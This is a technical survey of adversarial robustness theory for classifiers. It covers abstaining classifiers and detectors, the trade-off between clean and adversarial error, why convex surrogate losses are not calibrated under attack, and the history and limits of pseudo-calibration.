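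The test assumes that a very robust but very slow classifier would be a surprise. It would not be if unlimited computing time is what robust classification needs, as a defender of the 12 papers could argue. Tramèr does not know whether it is, but gives reasons for doubt. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones, which points to a lack of data rather than of computing power. The constructed classifier is also trained in the ordinary way and has unlimited time only when it classifies an input. Robust classification does require enormous computation on some artificial tasks, but probably not on photographs, since people easily recognise slightly altered ones.

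Results for provable defences closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a provable robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255 (the largest allowed change to any pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range) implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The best efficient detector with a proof reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The proofs make these figures trustworthy, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing time could raise the provable accuracy of existing classifiers without making them more robust.

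### Attempts at an efficient version

Turning a classifier into a detector is easier to make practical than the reverse. Leino and colleagues' classifier has an extra output for abstention, which the network computes from an upper bound on how fast its scores can change. It abstains unless the bound guarantees that its chosen label scores highest throughout the ball. This adds almost no computing time, and the network always abstains when the label changes within the ball, but a loose bound also causes needless abstentions.

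Palumbo and colleagues use a heuristic instead. For each input, their detector runs projected gradient descent to look for a nearby point with a different label, and abstains if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained against attacks of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 56.4% at that budget. With the abstention rule, it had the same accuracy at 8/255, as the theorem predicts, while a network trained for 8/255 without abstention had 47.8%. A larger network had 60.2% at 4/255 without abstention and 60.1% at 8/255 with it, and on CIFAR-100 both figures were 30.7%. These results are not guaranteed, because the search can miss a change of label and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy.

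The gain also depends heavily on not penalizing abstentions on altered images. In another of their experiments, on MNIST, a detector of this kind had a robust accuracy of 96.8% while abstaining on 85.2% of the inputs, which a human team would have had to read. Nearly all of these abstentions must have been on altered images, because abstentions on clean images count as errors.

Palumbo and colleagues show that, in theory, abstention achieves more when combined with retraining on the batch of test inputs. Retraining alone has a guarantee at attack budget γ if some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors at budget 2γ. With abstention added, some classifier only needs to make no errors at 2γ/3, so the same data can support three times the attack budget. However, under this weaker condition their algorithm may fail to find any classifier that qualifies.

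No efficient construction is yet known for the opposite direction, turning a detector into a classifier that always answers, and Tramèr thinks one is implausible by this route. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove an equivalence that does preserve computing time, but for a different pair of tasks. Their detector must flag the inputs on which a published classifier errs. Their mitigator may compute a fresh answer, but may also flag inputs and decline responsibility for them. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by flagging any input on which the fresh answer differs from the published classifier's. Because the mitigator can still abstain, the equivalence doesn't yield an efficient classifier that always answers.

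### Clean performance against robustness

In the worked example, a wider band gave fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove a similar result using much the same two errors as Laidlaw and Feizi. The nominal error is measured on clean inputs and counts abstentions, while the adversarial error is measured on altered inputs and does not. Wherever the abstention region lies, enlarging it strictly raises the nominal error and strictly lowers the adversarial error.

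The proof is short. Suppose the classifier starts to abstain on an additional set of points. Every clean input in this set that it used to label correctly becomes an error, and clean inputs that it used to mislabel were errors already, so the nominal error rises. Every altered input in the set that it used to mislabel stops being an error, so the adversarial error falls. Nothing changes outside the set. (The published proof assigns the altered inputs to the wrong halves of the added region, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

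The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The new abstention region contains the old one. For two regions of which neither contains the other, one can be better on both counts.
- The boundary between the labels stays where it is.
- Altered inputs follow a fixed distribution, which does not respond to the new region.
- The added set contains some clean inputs that the classifier labelled correctly and some altered ones that it mislabelled. Otherwise an error may stay the same.

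The fixed distribution looks like the most doubtful of these, because a real attacker would adapt. But even against the worst attack in the ball, enlarging the abstention region cannot raise the adversarial error, because it only removes points where the attacker can get a wrong label. The error may stay the same if the attacker always has another such point within reach.

Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the theorem with inputs that are single positive numbers. The two classes are equally common and have exponential distributions with rates 1.5 and 0.5. The attacker changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the classes more alike. Without abstention, a classifier with its boundary at ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the two clean densities cross, has a nominal error of 0.31 and an adversarial error of 0.40. If the classifier abstains between 0.8 and 1.4, the nominal error rises to 0.40 and the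 adversarial error falls to 0.31. The nominal error rises because it counts abstentions, which make up 17.6% of responses to clean inputs. Wrong answers on clean inputs fall from 30.8% to 22.6%.

For inputs of this kind, Al Makdah and colleagues also derive a condition that the best band must satisfy. Moving either edge outwards slightly must give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. If one edge had a higher rate, the classifier could extend the band there and pull in the other edge, lowering adversarial error without raising nominal error. In the example, the rates are about 0.89 at the 0.8 edge and 0.90 at the 1.4 edge, so this band is close to the best one with a nominal error of 0.40. Using the condition requires knowing the distribution of the altered inputs, which a defender rarely knows.

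Al Makdah and colleagues also tested the trade-off on MNIST, which has ten labels and to which the theorem does not directly apply. They trained four classifiers with different limits on how fast the output could change, let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, and gradually raised the confidence threshold below which a classifier abstains. In all four, the nominal error rose and the adversarial error fell until the classifiers abstained on every input. They leave open whether a defender could get a better trade-off by moving the boundary between the labels together with the abstention region.

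## Calibrated surrogate losses and why convex losses fail under attack

Training on a surrogate loss is useful only if a low surrogate loss implies a low target loss. The common convex losses meet this condition when there is no attacker but fail it under attack, even for linear classifiers. This failure does not depend on abstention, so it is simplest to start with classifiers that cannot abstain.

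For such a classifier, the target in the running example is the robust 0-1 loss, which is 1 when yα ≤ γ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the two labels gives its conditional risk at an input with posterior η and score α:

- 1 − η if α > γ
- η if α < −γ
- 1 if −γ ≤ α ≤ γ

A score between −γ and γ is the worst choice whatever η is, because the classifier will be wrong under attack with either label. For example, if γ = 0.1 and the score is 0.05, the classifier is already wrong if the label is −1, and if the label is +1 the attacker can lower the score to −0.05. Any score beyond γ on the side of the more likely label is optimal. If an input has length γ or less, no weight vector of length 1 can give it such a score, so all linear classifiers do equally badly on it.

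### Calibration of a loss

Let φ be a margin loss, which means a loss that depends only on yα, like the hinge loss. Write C_φ(α, η) for its conditional risk and C_γ(α, η) for that of the target. For a given class of classifiers, let C*_φ(η, x) and C*_γ(η, x) be the lowest values that classifiers in the class can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, at the input x. The loss φ is calibrated if for every x, every η and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every classifier f in the class:

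if C_φ(f(x), η) < C*_φ(η, x) + δ, then C_γ(f(x), η) < C*_γ(η, x) + ε.

So at each input, a classifier that nearly minimises the surrogate risk also nearly minimises the target risk. Bao and colleagues take this definition from a 2007 paper by Ingo Steinwart. The definition takes both minima at the given input x, but the 2020 version of their paper mistakenly took them over all inputs at once.

The calibration function is a convenient way to check the condition. It is the smallest surrogate excess among classifiers that are bad by at least ε on the target:

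δ̄(ε, η, x) = inf { C_φ(f(x), η) − C*_φ(η, x) : C_γ(f(x), η) − C*_γ(η, x) ≥ ε }.

A loss is calibrated exactly when this function is positive for every ε, η and x. If it is zero for some ε, η and x, a classifier can get arbitrarily close to the best surrogate risk at x while its target risk there remains at least ε above the best possible.

Without an attacker, the hinge loss at an input of length r with η = 0.6 has conditional risk 1 − 0.2α for scores α between −1 and 1, so the lowest value a linear classifier can reach is 1 − 0.2r. Answering −1 requires a negative score, where the risk is above 1. The calibration function is therefore 0.2r for any ε up to 0.2, the amount the wrong answer adds to the chance of error.

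This value is positive for every r above 0, but it shrinks to zero as the input gets shorter, so each input has its own δ and no single δ works for all of them. Uniform calibration is a stronger condition that requires δ to depend only on ε, and the hinge loss does not meet it here. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses the non-uniform condition, partly because proving that a loss fails the weaker condition is a stronger negative result.

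Under attack, no continuous margin loss is uniformly calibrated for linear classifiers on the whole unit ball. If an input's norm is only slightly greater than γ, its safe scores are only slightly above γ. By continuity, their surrogate risk is almost the same as that of the unsafe score γ. Bao and colleagues therefore calculate their calibration functions on inputs whose norm exceeds γ by some fixed amount.

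Calibration of a loss is a mathematical relation between a surrogate loss, a target loss and a class of classifiers. It is different from the more familiar calibration of a classifier's confidence, which is a property of a trained classifier on some data and which one can estimate from a test set. A classifier has calibrated confidence if, among the inputs to which it gives a label with 80% probability, about 80% have that label.

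A surrogate loss can be calibrated to a target loss even if the probability η can't be recovered from the score that minimizes its conditional risk, and the reverse is also possible. With unrestricted scores, the hinge loss has its lowest conditional risk at a score of 1 both when η = 0.6 and when η = 0.9, so the score doesn't determine η. It is still calibrated to the ordinary 0-1 loss. The logistic loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)), has its lowest conditional risk at α = ln(η/(1 − η)), which gives η exactly, but it is not calibrated to the robust 0-1 loss.

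### Why convex losses fail

Without an attacker, convexity does not prevent a loss from being calibrated. Bao and colleagues quote a 2006 theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe that, if classifiers can be any function, a convex margin loss is calibrated to the 0-1 loss exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The hinge, logistic and squared losses all qualify.

For the robust 0-1 loss, Bao and colleagues prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. The shortest version of the argument, which is in *A Finer Calibration Analysis*, looks at an input longer than γ with η = 1/2:

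1. The target risk is 1 for scores between −γ and γ and 1/2 for all others. A calibrated loss must therefore have a higher conditional risk on the whole interval from −γ to γ than at the best score outside it.
2. The surrogate risk at η = 1/2 is the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). By convexity, this average is at least φ(0), the value at the midpoint of α and −α.
3. A score of 0 gives exactly φ(0), so it attains the minimum. A linear classifier gives this score whenever its weight vector is perpendicular to the input.
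4. At that score the surrogate excess is 0 and the target excess is 1/2. The calibration function is therefore 0 at ε = 1/2, and the loss is not calibrated.

Without an attacker, the same minimum at 0 would be harmless. When both labels are equally likely, either prediction is wrong half the time, so the sign of the score doesn't matter. An attacker raises the error rate for scores near zero, whatever their sign.

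With the logistic loss, the problem occurs at values of η near 1/2 as well as at exactly 1/2. At η = 0.52, the conditional logistic risk is lowest at a score of ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08. With γ = 0.1, this score is within the attacker's reach and the target risk is 1, while any score above 0.1 would lower it to 0.48. Moving the score from 0.08 to just over 0.1 would raise the logistic risk by only about 0.00005. For this γ, the same failure occurs whenever η is between about 0.475 and 0.525. The range widens as the attacker's budget grows, reaching about 0.38 to 0.62 at γ = 0.5.

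The hinge loss is much less affected. At η = 0.52 its conditional risk is 1 − 0.04α, which is lowest at the largest available score. It fails only at η = 1/2, where the risk is 1 at every score from −1 to 1, so minimizing the risk does not rule out the vulnerable scores.

### Adversarial training and other classifiers

Adversarial training normally includes the attack in the training loss by using a worst-case surrogate, the largest value of φ(y·f(x′)) over the ball around x. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that this surrogate is not calibrated if φ is convex and non-increasing.

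For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss is φ(yα − γ), the original loss shifted right by γ. At η = 1/2, the conditional risk is the average of φ(α − γ) and φ(−α − γ). By convexity, this is at least φ(−γ), which a score of 0 attains. The shift applies equally to both labels, so it does little to move the minimising score away from 0. For the logistic loss at η = 0.52 and γ = 0.1, the shift raises the minimising score from 0.080 to about 0.084, which is still below γ, so an attacker can change its sign.

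Awasthi and colleagues extend the negative results from linear classifiers to generalised linear models, neural networks and the class of all measurable functions. The main requirement is that, for some input, one classifier in the class labels the whole ball around it +1 and another labels the whole ball −1. If a class contains −f whenever it contains f and has no such input, every classifier in it has a target risk of 1 at every input, so every surrogate is trivially calibrated.

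For flexible classifiers, the plain and worst-case losses fail for different reasons. A plain margin loss depends only on the score at x. A flexible classifier can have the ideal score there and the opposite sign a short distance away, so the plain loss fails at every η. The worst-case loss takes the whole ball into account and fails only at η = 1/2. At η = 0.52, for example, the worst-case logistic loss is lowest when the score is about 0.08 throughout the ball, so the attacker can't find a negative score. At η = 1/2, the best constant score is 0. A classifier whose score alternates between tiny positive and tiny negative values has almost the same surrogate risk, but the attacker can make it give a wrong answer with either label.

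Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, use such ripples to repair a weakness in the earlier proofs. Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels, which makes convex losses fail even without an attacker. If an input has both labels equally often, a score of 0 minimizes the expected convex loss but has a 0-1 risk of 1, while a small positive score has a risk of 1/2. Meunier and colleagues argue that the convention is therefore unsuitable for studying calibration, and they count a score of zero as a prediction of +1.

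The objection does not affect the linear case, where an input with score 0 has points of both signs within reach. But the proof for neural networks under the worst-case loss relies on a classifier whose score is 0 everywhere. If zero means +1, that classifier is optimal at η = 1/2, so the proof fails. The result still holds because we can replace the zero function with a function that has small ripples. Meunier and colleagues prove this for the class of all measurable functions, and the same fix works for networks that can shrink their last layer's weights towards zero.

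Later work has made the negative results broader. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that for the same kinds of classifier, worst-case convex losses have no useful bound on the excess target risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, compare classifiers that need not be close to any minimum. They prove that a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with a robust accuracy near zero. (With two labels, cross-entropy is the logistic loss.)

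A classifier can have a lower average logistic loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose 100 inputs all have label +1, and each classifier's score is constant in the ball around each input. One classifier gives every input a score of 0.001, so it is right on all of them, and its average logistic loss is 0.693. Another gives 99 inputs a score of −0.001 and the last a score of 10. It is wrong on 99 inputs, but its average loss is lower, at 0.687.

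Requiring a surrogate to always rank classifiers in the right order is stricter than requiring calibration, which concerns only what happens close to the minimum. Le and colleagues show that only multiples of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant for each label, meet this requirement. Every continuous surrogate that is useful for training fails it, including calibrated ones.

### Non-convex losses that are calibrated

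The proof of the negative result also shows what a better loss needs. At η = 1/2, the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) should be higher between −γ and γ than outside, which requires a hump around zero. Bao and colleagues look for such losses among those that are bounded, continuous and non-increasing. They also assume that φ(−α) > φ(α) for scores α between γ and 1, and that the conditional risk is quasi-concave in α for every η. A quasi-concave function can have a hill but no valley, so on any interval its minimum is at one of the ends. Under these assumptions, φ is calibrated to the robust 0-1 loss for linear classifiers if and only if

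φ(γ) + φ(−γ) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above γ and up to 1.

To see why this is enough, take η ≥ 1/2 and an input of length r > γ, and rewrite the conditional risk as

C_φ(α, η) = ½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] − (η − ½)[φ(−α) − φ(α)].

By the condition, moving the score from γ to r lowers the first term. It doesn't raise the rest of the risk, because φ never increases and so the second bracket never shrinks. So r has a lower risk than γ. If η > 1/2, r also has a lower risk than −r, because changing the sign of the score changes only the sign of the second bracket. All the bad scores then lie between −r and γ. By quasi-concavity, the minimum risk on that interval is at one of its ends, and r has a lower risk than either end. If η = 1/2, the only bad scores are those from −γ to γ, and the condition applies to them directly. The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

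The ordinary sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^α), does not satisfy the condition, since φ(α) + φ(−α) equals 1 at every score. Shifting it to the right by any β > 0 gives the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(α−β)), which is calibrated. The table compares it with the two convex losses at η = 0.52, for an input of length 1 and γ = 0.1.

| Score | Target risk | Logistic | Hinge | Shifted sigmoid (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
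| −1 | 0.52 | 0.8333 | 1.040 | 0.606 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6931 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.6923 | 0.997 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.7141 | 0.980 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.7933 | 0.960 | 0.589 |

The logistic loss is lowest at 0.08, where the target risk is 1. The shifted sigmoid loss is near its maximum there and falls on both sides, further toward the more likely label.

The ramp loss is a hinge loss capped at 1. Its shifted form is min{1, max{0, (1 − α + β)/2}}, which is calibrated when β is between 1 − γ and 1 + γ (0.9 and 1.1 in the running example). With a smaller shift, φ(α) + φ(−α) stays flat past γ, and with a larger one, the loss equals 1 for both labels over too wide a range of scores. Awasthi and colleagues use a version that is 1 for negative scores and falls linearly to 0 at a score k. For linear classifiers, this loss is calibrated exactly when k > γ. With a smaller k, the loss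 would already be zero at scores whose sign the attacker can still flip.

Neural networks need the worst-case version of these losses because the plain losses fail. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the worst-case version of their loss is calibrated for every k > 0 and for any class that contains −f whenever it contains f, including neural networks. Meunier and colleagues obtain a similar result for a wider family of shifted losses, including the shifted sigmoid, when classifiers can be any measurable function.

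These losses lack the main advantage of convex ones, which is that they are easier to minimise. Calibration's guarantee covers only classifiers that nearly minimise the surrogate risk, and gradient descent on a non-convex loss may stop far from the minimum. The bounded losses are also nearly flat at very negative scores, so their gradients are small where the classifier is most wrong.

### Keeping the posterior away from 1/2

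The alternative is to keep a convex loss and restrict the data. Massart's noise condition requires |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at almost every input, for some fixed ξ > 0. With ξ = 0.1, for example, η is never between 0.45 and 0.55. Bao and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the hinge loss is then calibrated for any ξ > 0, and the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ > tanh(γ/2). Above this threshold, the best logistic score, ln(η/(1 − η)), is too far from zero for the attacker to change its sign. At γ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.05, which corresponds to the range of η from 0.475 to 0.525 found above.

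The condition is demanding because η must pass through 1/2 if it varies continuously from one class to the other, with data all the way across. In one of Bao and colleagues' simulations, the two classes are overlapping normal distributions, so the condition fails for every ξ. Even so, training with the hinge loss came close to the best possible robust error, while the logistic loss did not. Bao and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition might be enough for some convex losses.

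Calibration concerns one input at a time and does not by itself guarantee a low total risk. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves a bound for worst-case losses, including convex ones, but the bound requires the noise condition to hold for the data after an optimal attack, not just for the clean data. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with equal numbers of +1s at 0.05 and −1s at −0.05. On the clean data η is always 0 or 1, the best possible case, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move both groups to 0, where η is 1/2. Frank leaves open which conditions on the clean data would rule this out in general.

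### Ramp and hinge losses in experiments

Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibrated and convex losses with two normally distributed classes in the plane. They flipped the labels of the positive examples in a strip next to the line halfway between the classes, which put noise where the classifier has to draw its boundary. They found the best linear classifier under a calibrated shifted ramp loss and under a shifted hinge loss, which is convex. Under the ramp loss, 1.2% of inputs were within 0.1 of the decision boundary, and so vulnerable to an attack with that budget, compared with 10.4% under the hinge loss. The ramp classifier was therefore more robust, but it made more errors on clean inputs. The example shows that the problem can be large, but not that it usually is, because the data are artificial and the noise is in the worst place for a convex loss.

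Their results on MNIST are more mixed. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits and measured the robust error at γ = 0.1. The logistic loss did badly, with errors between 26% and 32%. The ramp loss had errors between 3% and 23%, and it beat the hinge loss on six of the nine tasks and tied on one. But the hinge loss beat the shifted sigmoid on seven tasks, although the sigmoid is calibrated and the hinge loss is not. When the task was to tell 0 from 5, the hinge loss had an error of 23% and the sigmoid 34%.

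The ramp loss in this experiment had a shift of 0.5, well outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 in which it is calibrated at this budget, so its good results are not evidence for calibration either. The logistic loss fits the theory better, since it is the only loss whose best score is within the attacker's reach over a whole range of η. Calibration did not predict which of the other three losses would do best.

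## Pseudo-calibration: definition, origin and limits

The ramp loss that did well on MNIST, which has a shift of 0.5, is calibrated according to the 2020 version of Bao and colleagues' paper but not according to the corrected version. The two versions use the same loss and target but define calibration differently. The standard definition compares a classifier with the best that any classifier in the class can do at the same input. The 2020 definition, which other researchers later named pseudo-calibration, compares it with the best that any classifier can do at any input.

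### The two definitions

Both definitions start from the conditional risks C_φ(f(x), η) of the surrogate and C_γ(f(x), η) of the target. They differ in which minimum they compare these risks with:

- C*_φ(η, x) is the lowest value of C_φ(f(x), η) over all classifiers f in the class, with the input x fixed.
- C*_φ(η) is the lowest value over all classifiers f and all inputs x together. Awasthi and colleagues call it the pseudo-minimal risk.

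In the second minimum x varies while η stays fixed, as though every input could have the same mix of labels. The target has the same two minima, C*_γ(η, x) and C*_γ(η). A loss φ is pseudo-calibrated if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every η, every input x and every classifier f in the class:

if C_φ(f(x), η) < C*_φ(η) + δ, then C_γ(f(x), η) < C*_γ(η) + ε.

If we replace C*_φ(η) and C*_γ(η) with the minima at x, this becomes uniform calibration, the stricter form of calibration in which δ depends only on ε.

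The hinge loss illustrates how much the two minima can differ. For the linear classifiers of the running example, the conditional risk of a score α at η = 0.9 is 1 − 0.8α. An input of length 0.5 can have a score of at most 0.5, so its lowest possible risk is 0.6. The pseudo-minimal risk is 0.2, which requires a score of 1 and therefore an input of length 1. A classifier that gives the shorter input a score of 0.5 reaches the lowest possible risk for that input, but this is still 0.4 above the pseudo-minimal risk.

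(In the theory of sum-of-squares algorithms, pseudo-calibration is an unrelated technique for proving that such algorithms cannot detect structure hidden in random data.)

### How an error became a proof device

Bao and colleagues introduced the mistaken definition in their 2020 paper at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). Awasthi and colleagues point out that this definition agrees with the standard one when the class contains all measurable functions. Such a class can assign any score to any input, so the minimum is the same everywhere and x can safely be left out of the notation. Much of the earlier theory dealt with that class, which may explain the mistake.

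In April 2021, the first preprint of *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* presented the two definitions side by side. Awasthi and colleagues called the COLT definition "pseudo" and kept it "for convenience of proofs". Their second version, dated 4 May, described the error in fairly mild terms, calling the COLT calibration results "correct modulo subtle definition differences", but it also noted that the main positive theorem fails under the standard definition.

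In the same month, four of the five authors proved a corrected theorem in *A Finer Calibration Analysis*. Bao and colleagues also published a correction that month, in which they called their original definition wrong and replaced it with the standard one. In the NeurIPS version of *Calibration and Consistency*, which appeared at the end of the year, Awasthi and colleagues used the standard definition and no longer needed pseudo-calibration in the main text.

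Pseudo-calibration began as a mistake that turned out to simplify some proofs. Nobody designed it to meet a special need of adversarial problems. Shah and colleagues took it up again in 2024 for classifiers that abstain.

### Why it simplifies proofs

For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, both conditional risks depend on only two numbers, the score α and the posterior η. The true minimal risk also depends on the input's length r, because the available scores run from −r to r. The pseudo-minimal risk uses scores from −1 to 1 for every input. To test a loss, one can fix η, plot the surrogate risk over that interval, and check that the curve is strictly higher at the bad scores than at its lowest point.

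The 2020 version of Bao and colleagues' paper turns this into a formula. Let the surrogate pseudo-excess be C_φ(α, η) − C*_φ(η). For each η and ε, the formula gives its smallest value among the scores whose target risk is at least ε above C*_γ(η):

- If ε is greater than both η and 1 − η, no score is that bad, and the value is infinite.
- If ε is at most the larger of η and 1 − η but greater than |2η − 1|, only the scores from −γ to γ are bad enough.
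- If ε is at most |2η − 1|, the scores with the wrong sign count as well.

At η = 0.6, for example, the pseudo-minimal target risk is 0.4. A score within γ of zero has a target risk of 1, which is 0.6 above this minimum. A score below −γ has a target risk of 0.6, which is 0.2 above it. We therefore need to check only the scores within γ of zero for ε = 0.3, but also the scores below −γ for ε = 0.1. The loss is pseudo-calibrated if, for every ε, the lowest of these values over all η is positive.

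For neural networks, the target risk depends on the lowest and highest scores in the ball around the input. Awasthi and colleagues state the pseudo-calibration condition in terms of those two scores and η. This helps considerably, because finding the worst point in a ball is difficult even for a network with one hidden layer.

### When the two notions coincide

The simpler test is correct when both minima are equal at every input, since the two definitions are then identical. Awasthi and colleagues give conditions for this.

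If every input can robustly get either label, the lowest target risk at each input is the smaller of η and 1 − η. An input x can robustly get either label if one classifier in the class has a positive score throughout the ball of radius γ around x, and another has a negative score throughout it.

The condition for the surrogate depends on the type of loss. With a plain margin loss, it is enough that the class can give each input any real score. With the worst-case version of the ramp loss that reaches zero at a score k, the class must contain one classifier with scores above k throughout the ball and another with scores below −k throughout the ball.

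If only the target's minimum is the same everywhere, calibration still implies pseudo-calibration. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose φ is uniformly calibrated, and let δ be the value that goes with some ε. Suppose also that C_φ(f(x), η) < C*_φ(η) + δ.
2. A minimum over all inputs cannot exceed the minimum at one of them, so C*_φ(η) ≤ C*_φ(η, x). Therefore C_φ(f(x), η) < C*_φ(η, x) + δ.
3. By calibration, C_γ(f(x), η) < C*_γ(η, x) + ε. The target's minimum is the same everywhere, so the right-hand side equals C*_γ(η) + ε, as pseudo-calibration requires.

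A loss that fails pseudo-calibration therefore cannot be uniformly calibrated. Awasthi and colleagues use this fact in the preprint to prove their negative results for neural networks and for generalised linear models, which apply a non-decreasing function to w·x and add a constant. Pseudo-calibration does not by itself imply uniform calibration, so a positive result about pseudo-calibration also needs the surrogate's minimum to be the same everywhere.

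No surrogate can be pseudo-calibrated if its minimum is the same at every input but the target's is not. One example is the class of linear classifiers with weight vectors of any length, on inputs anywhere in the unit ball except the origin. An input of length 0.05 can get any score, so the risk under a margin loss can come arbitrarily close to its pseudo-minimal value there. But the decision boundary passes through the origin, 0.05 away, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always make the classifier wrong. The target risk at this input is therefore 1 for every classifier, at least 1/2 above its pseudo-minimal value. Every margin loss fails the pseudo-calibration test here, even though no other loss could lower the target risk.

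The linear classifiers above do not satisfy the condition on the target, although Awasthi and colleagues describe it as "easily satisfied for any non-trivial class". The preprint's neural networks do not satisfy it on the whole unit ball either. They have no constant terms, so they always output 0 at the origin, and no input within γ of the origin can robustly get a label. The preprint therefore excludes short inputs. The first version still included inputs of length exactly γ, for which the condition fails, and the second version removed them.

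The condition on the surrogate is also restrictive because a network with bounded weights cannot produce arbitrarily large scores. For such networks, the preprint proves that the worst-case ramp loss is pseudo-calibrated if the weights are large enough, but it derives calibration from this only by letting the output weights grow without limit. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* removes this restriction by working directly with non-uniform calibration, where δ may depend on the input and on η.

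### The gap for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, both minima vary with the input. For example, if an input has length 0.05 and the attack budget is γ = 0.1, every classifier gives the input a score between −0.05 and 0.05, and the attacker can reach the decision boundary whichever label is correct. The robust loss is therefore 1 for every classifier and both labels, so the lowest target risk at this input is 1 and the true excess is 0.

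The pseudo-minimal target risk is the smaller of η and 1 − η, which a classifier can reach only on inputs longer than γ. At the short input, every classifier's risk exceeds this value by at least 1/2, and by 0.9 when η = 0.9. The pseudo-excess therefore includes error that no classifier could avoid.

These unavoidable errors do not make pseudo-calibration harder to achieve than calibration, because the same scores also occur on longer inputs. An input of length 1 can get any score from −1 to 1, which is every score this class can produce. At such an input, the minima in the two definitions are equal. For these classifiers, pseudo-calibration is therefore the same as uniform calibration on the inputs of length 1. It leaves out inputs with lengths between γ and 1, where fewer scores are available.

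The ramp loss with a shift of 0.5 fails on exactly those inputs. The table gives its conditional risk at η = 1/2, with γ = 0.1.

| Score | Surrogate risk | Target risk | Shortest input that can have this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 |

On an input of length 1, the best score has a surrogate risk of 0.625, and the vulnerable scores near zero have 0.75. Minimizing the surrogate risk therefore moves the score away from zero, and the loss passes the test. On an input of length 0.3, every available score has a surrogate risk of 0.75. A score of 0 therefore minimizes the surrogate risk, but its target risk is 1/2 above the best possible, so the loss is not calibrated.

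Pseudo-calibration does not detect this because it compares the 0.75 with the 0.625 that only an input of length 1 can reach. If δ is below 0.125, no classifier comes within δ of the pseudo-minimal risk on the shorter input at this η. The condition "if the surrogate risk is nearly minimal" is then never met, so the definition does not constrain the classifier there.

Comparing this ramp loss with the hinge loss, which is convex and not calibrated, also shows what goes wrong. For scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the ramp loss is a straight line, equal to half the hinge loss plus 0.25. If no input in the data is longer than 0.5, minimising either loss therefore gives the same linear classifier.

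Even when a loss satisfies both definitions, pseudo-calibration can make the guarantee look much stronger than it is. For the shifted sigmoid loss with β = 0.5, again at η = 1/2 and γ = 0.1, the best safe score on an input of length 1 has a surrogate risk about 0.025 lower than the best vulnerable score. On an input of length 0.11, the difference is only about 0.00006. A classifier must therefore minimise the surrogate risk about 400 times more precisely at the shorter input to be sure of a safe score, but the pseudo-calibration function gives 0.025 at this η for every input.

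### What the correction changed

The negative result about convex losses still holds, because a convex loss already fails at η = 1/2 on inputs of length 1, which both definitions cover. The preprint noted that its theorem did not carry the result over, since linear classifiers with unit-norm weights do not meet the condition on the target. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* then proved the result directly under the standard definition.

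The positive result changed. In the 2020 version, a bounded, non-increasing loss for which φ(α) + φ(−α) is quasi-concave and φ(−1) > φ(1) was calibrated for linear classifiers exactly when

φ(γ) + φ(−γ) > φ(1) + φ(−1).

The corrected theorem requires φ(γ) + φ(−γ) to exceed φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with γ < α ≤ 1. The old condition is the case α = 1, which corresponds to inputs of length 1. Bao and colleagues also strengthened the assumptions, for example by requiring the conditional risk to be quasi-concave at every η, not only at η = 1/2.

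The effect varies greatly between losses. The table shows which shifts β satisfy each definition for linear classifiers when γ = 0.1.

| Loss | Pseudo-calibrated (2020 version) | Calibrated (standard definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, logistic, squared | Never | Never |
| Shifted sigmoid | Any β above 0 | Any β above 0 |
| Shifted ramp | β between 0 and 2 | β between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Shifted modified squared | β between −0.29 and 1 | β between about −0.09 and 0.1 |

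The modified squared loss is 1 for negative scores, (1 − α)² for scores from 0 to 1, and 0 for scores above 1. If its shift β is greater than γ, the loss is 1 for both labels at every score between −β and β. Every classifier then has the same surrogate risk on an input whose length is between γ and β. If the shift is too far below zero, the surrogate risk at η = 1/2 dips around a score of 0. The risk is lower again at scores further from 0, but a classifier cannot give those scores to an input only slightly longer than γ, so the score that minimizes the surrogate risk for that input is vulnerable.

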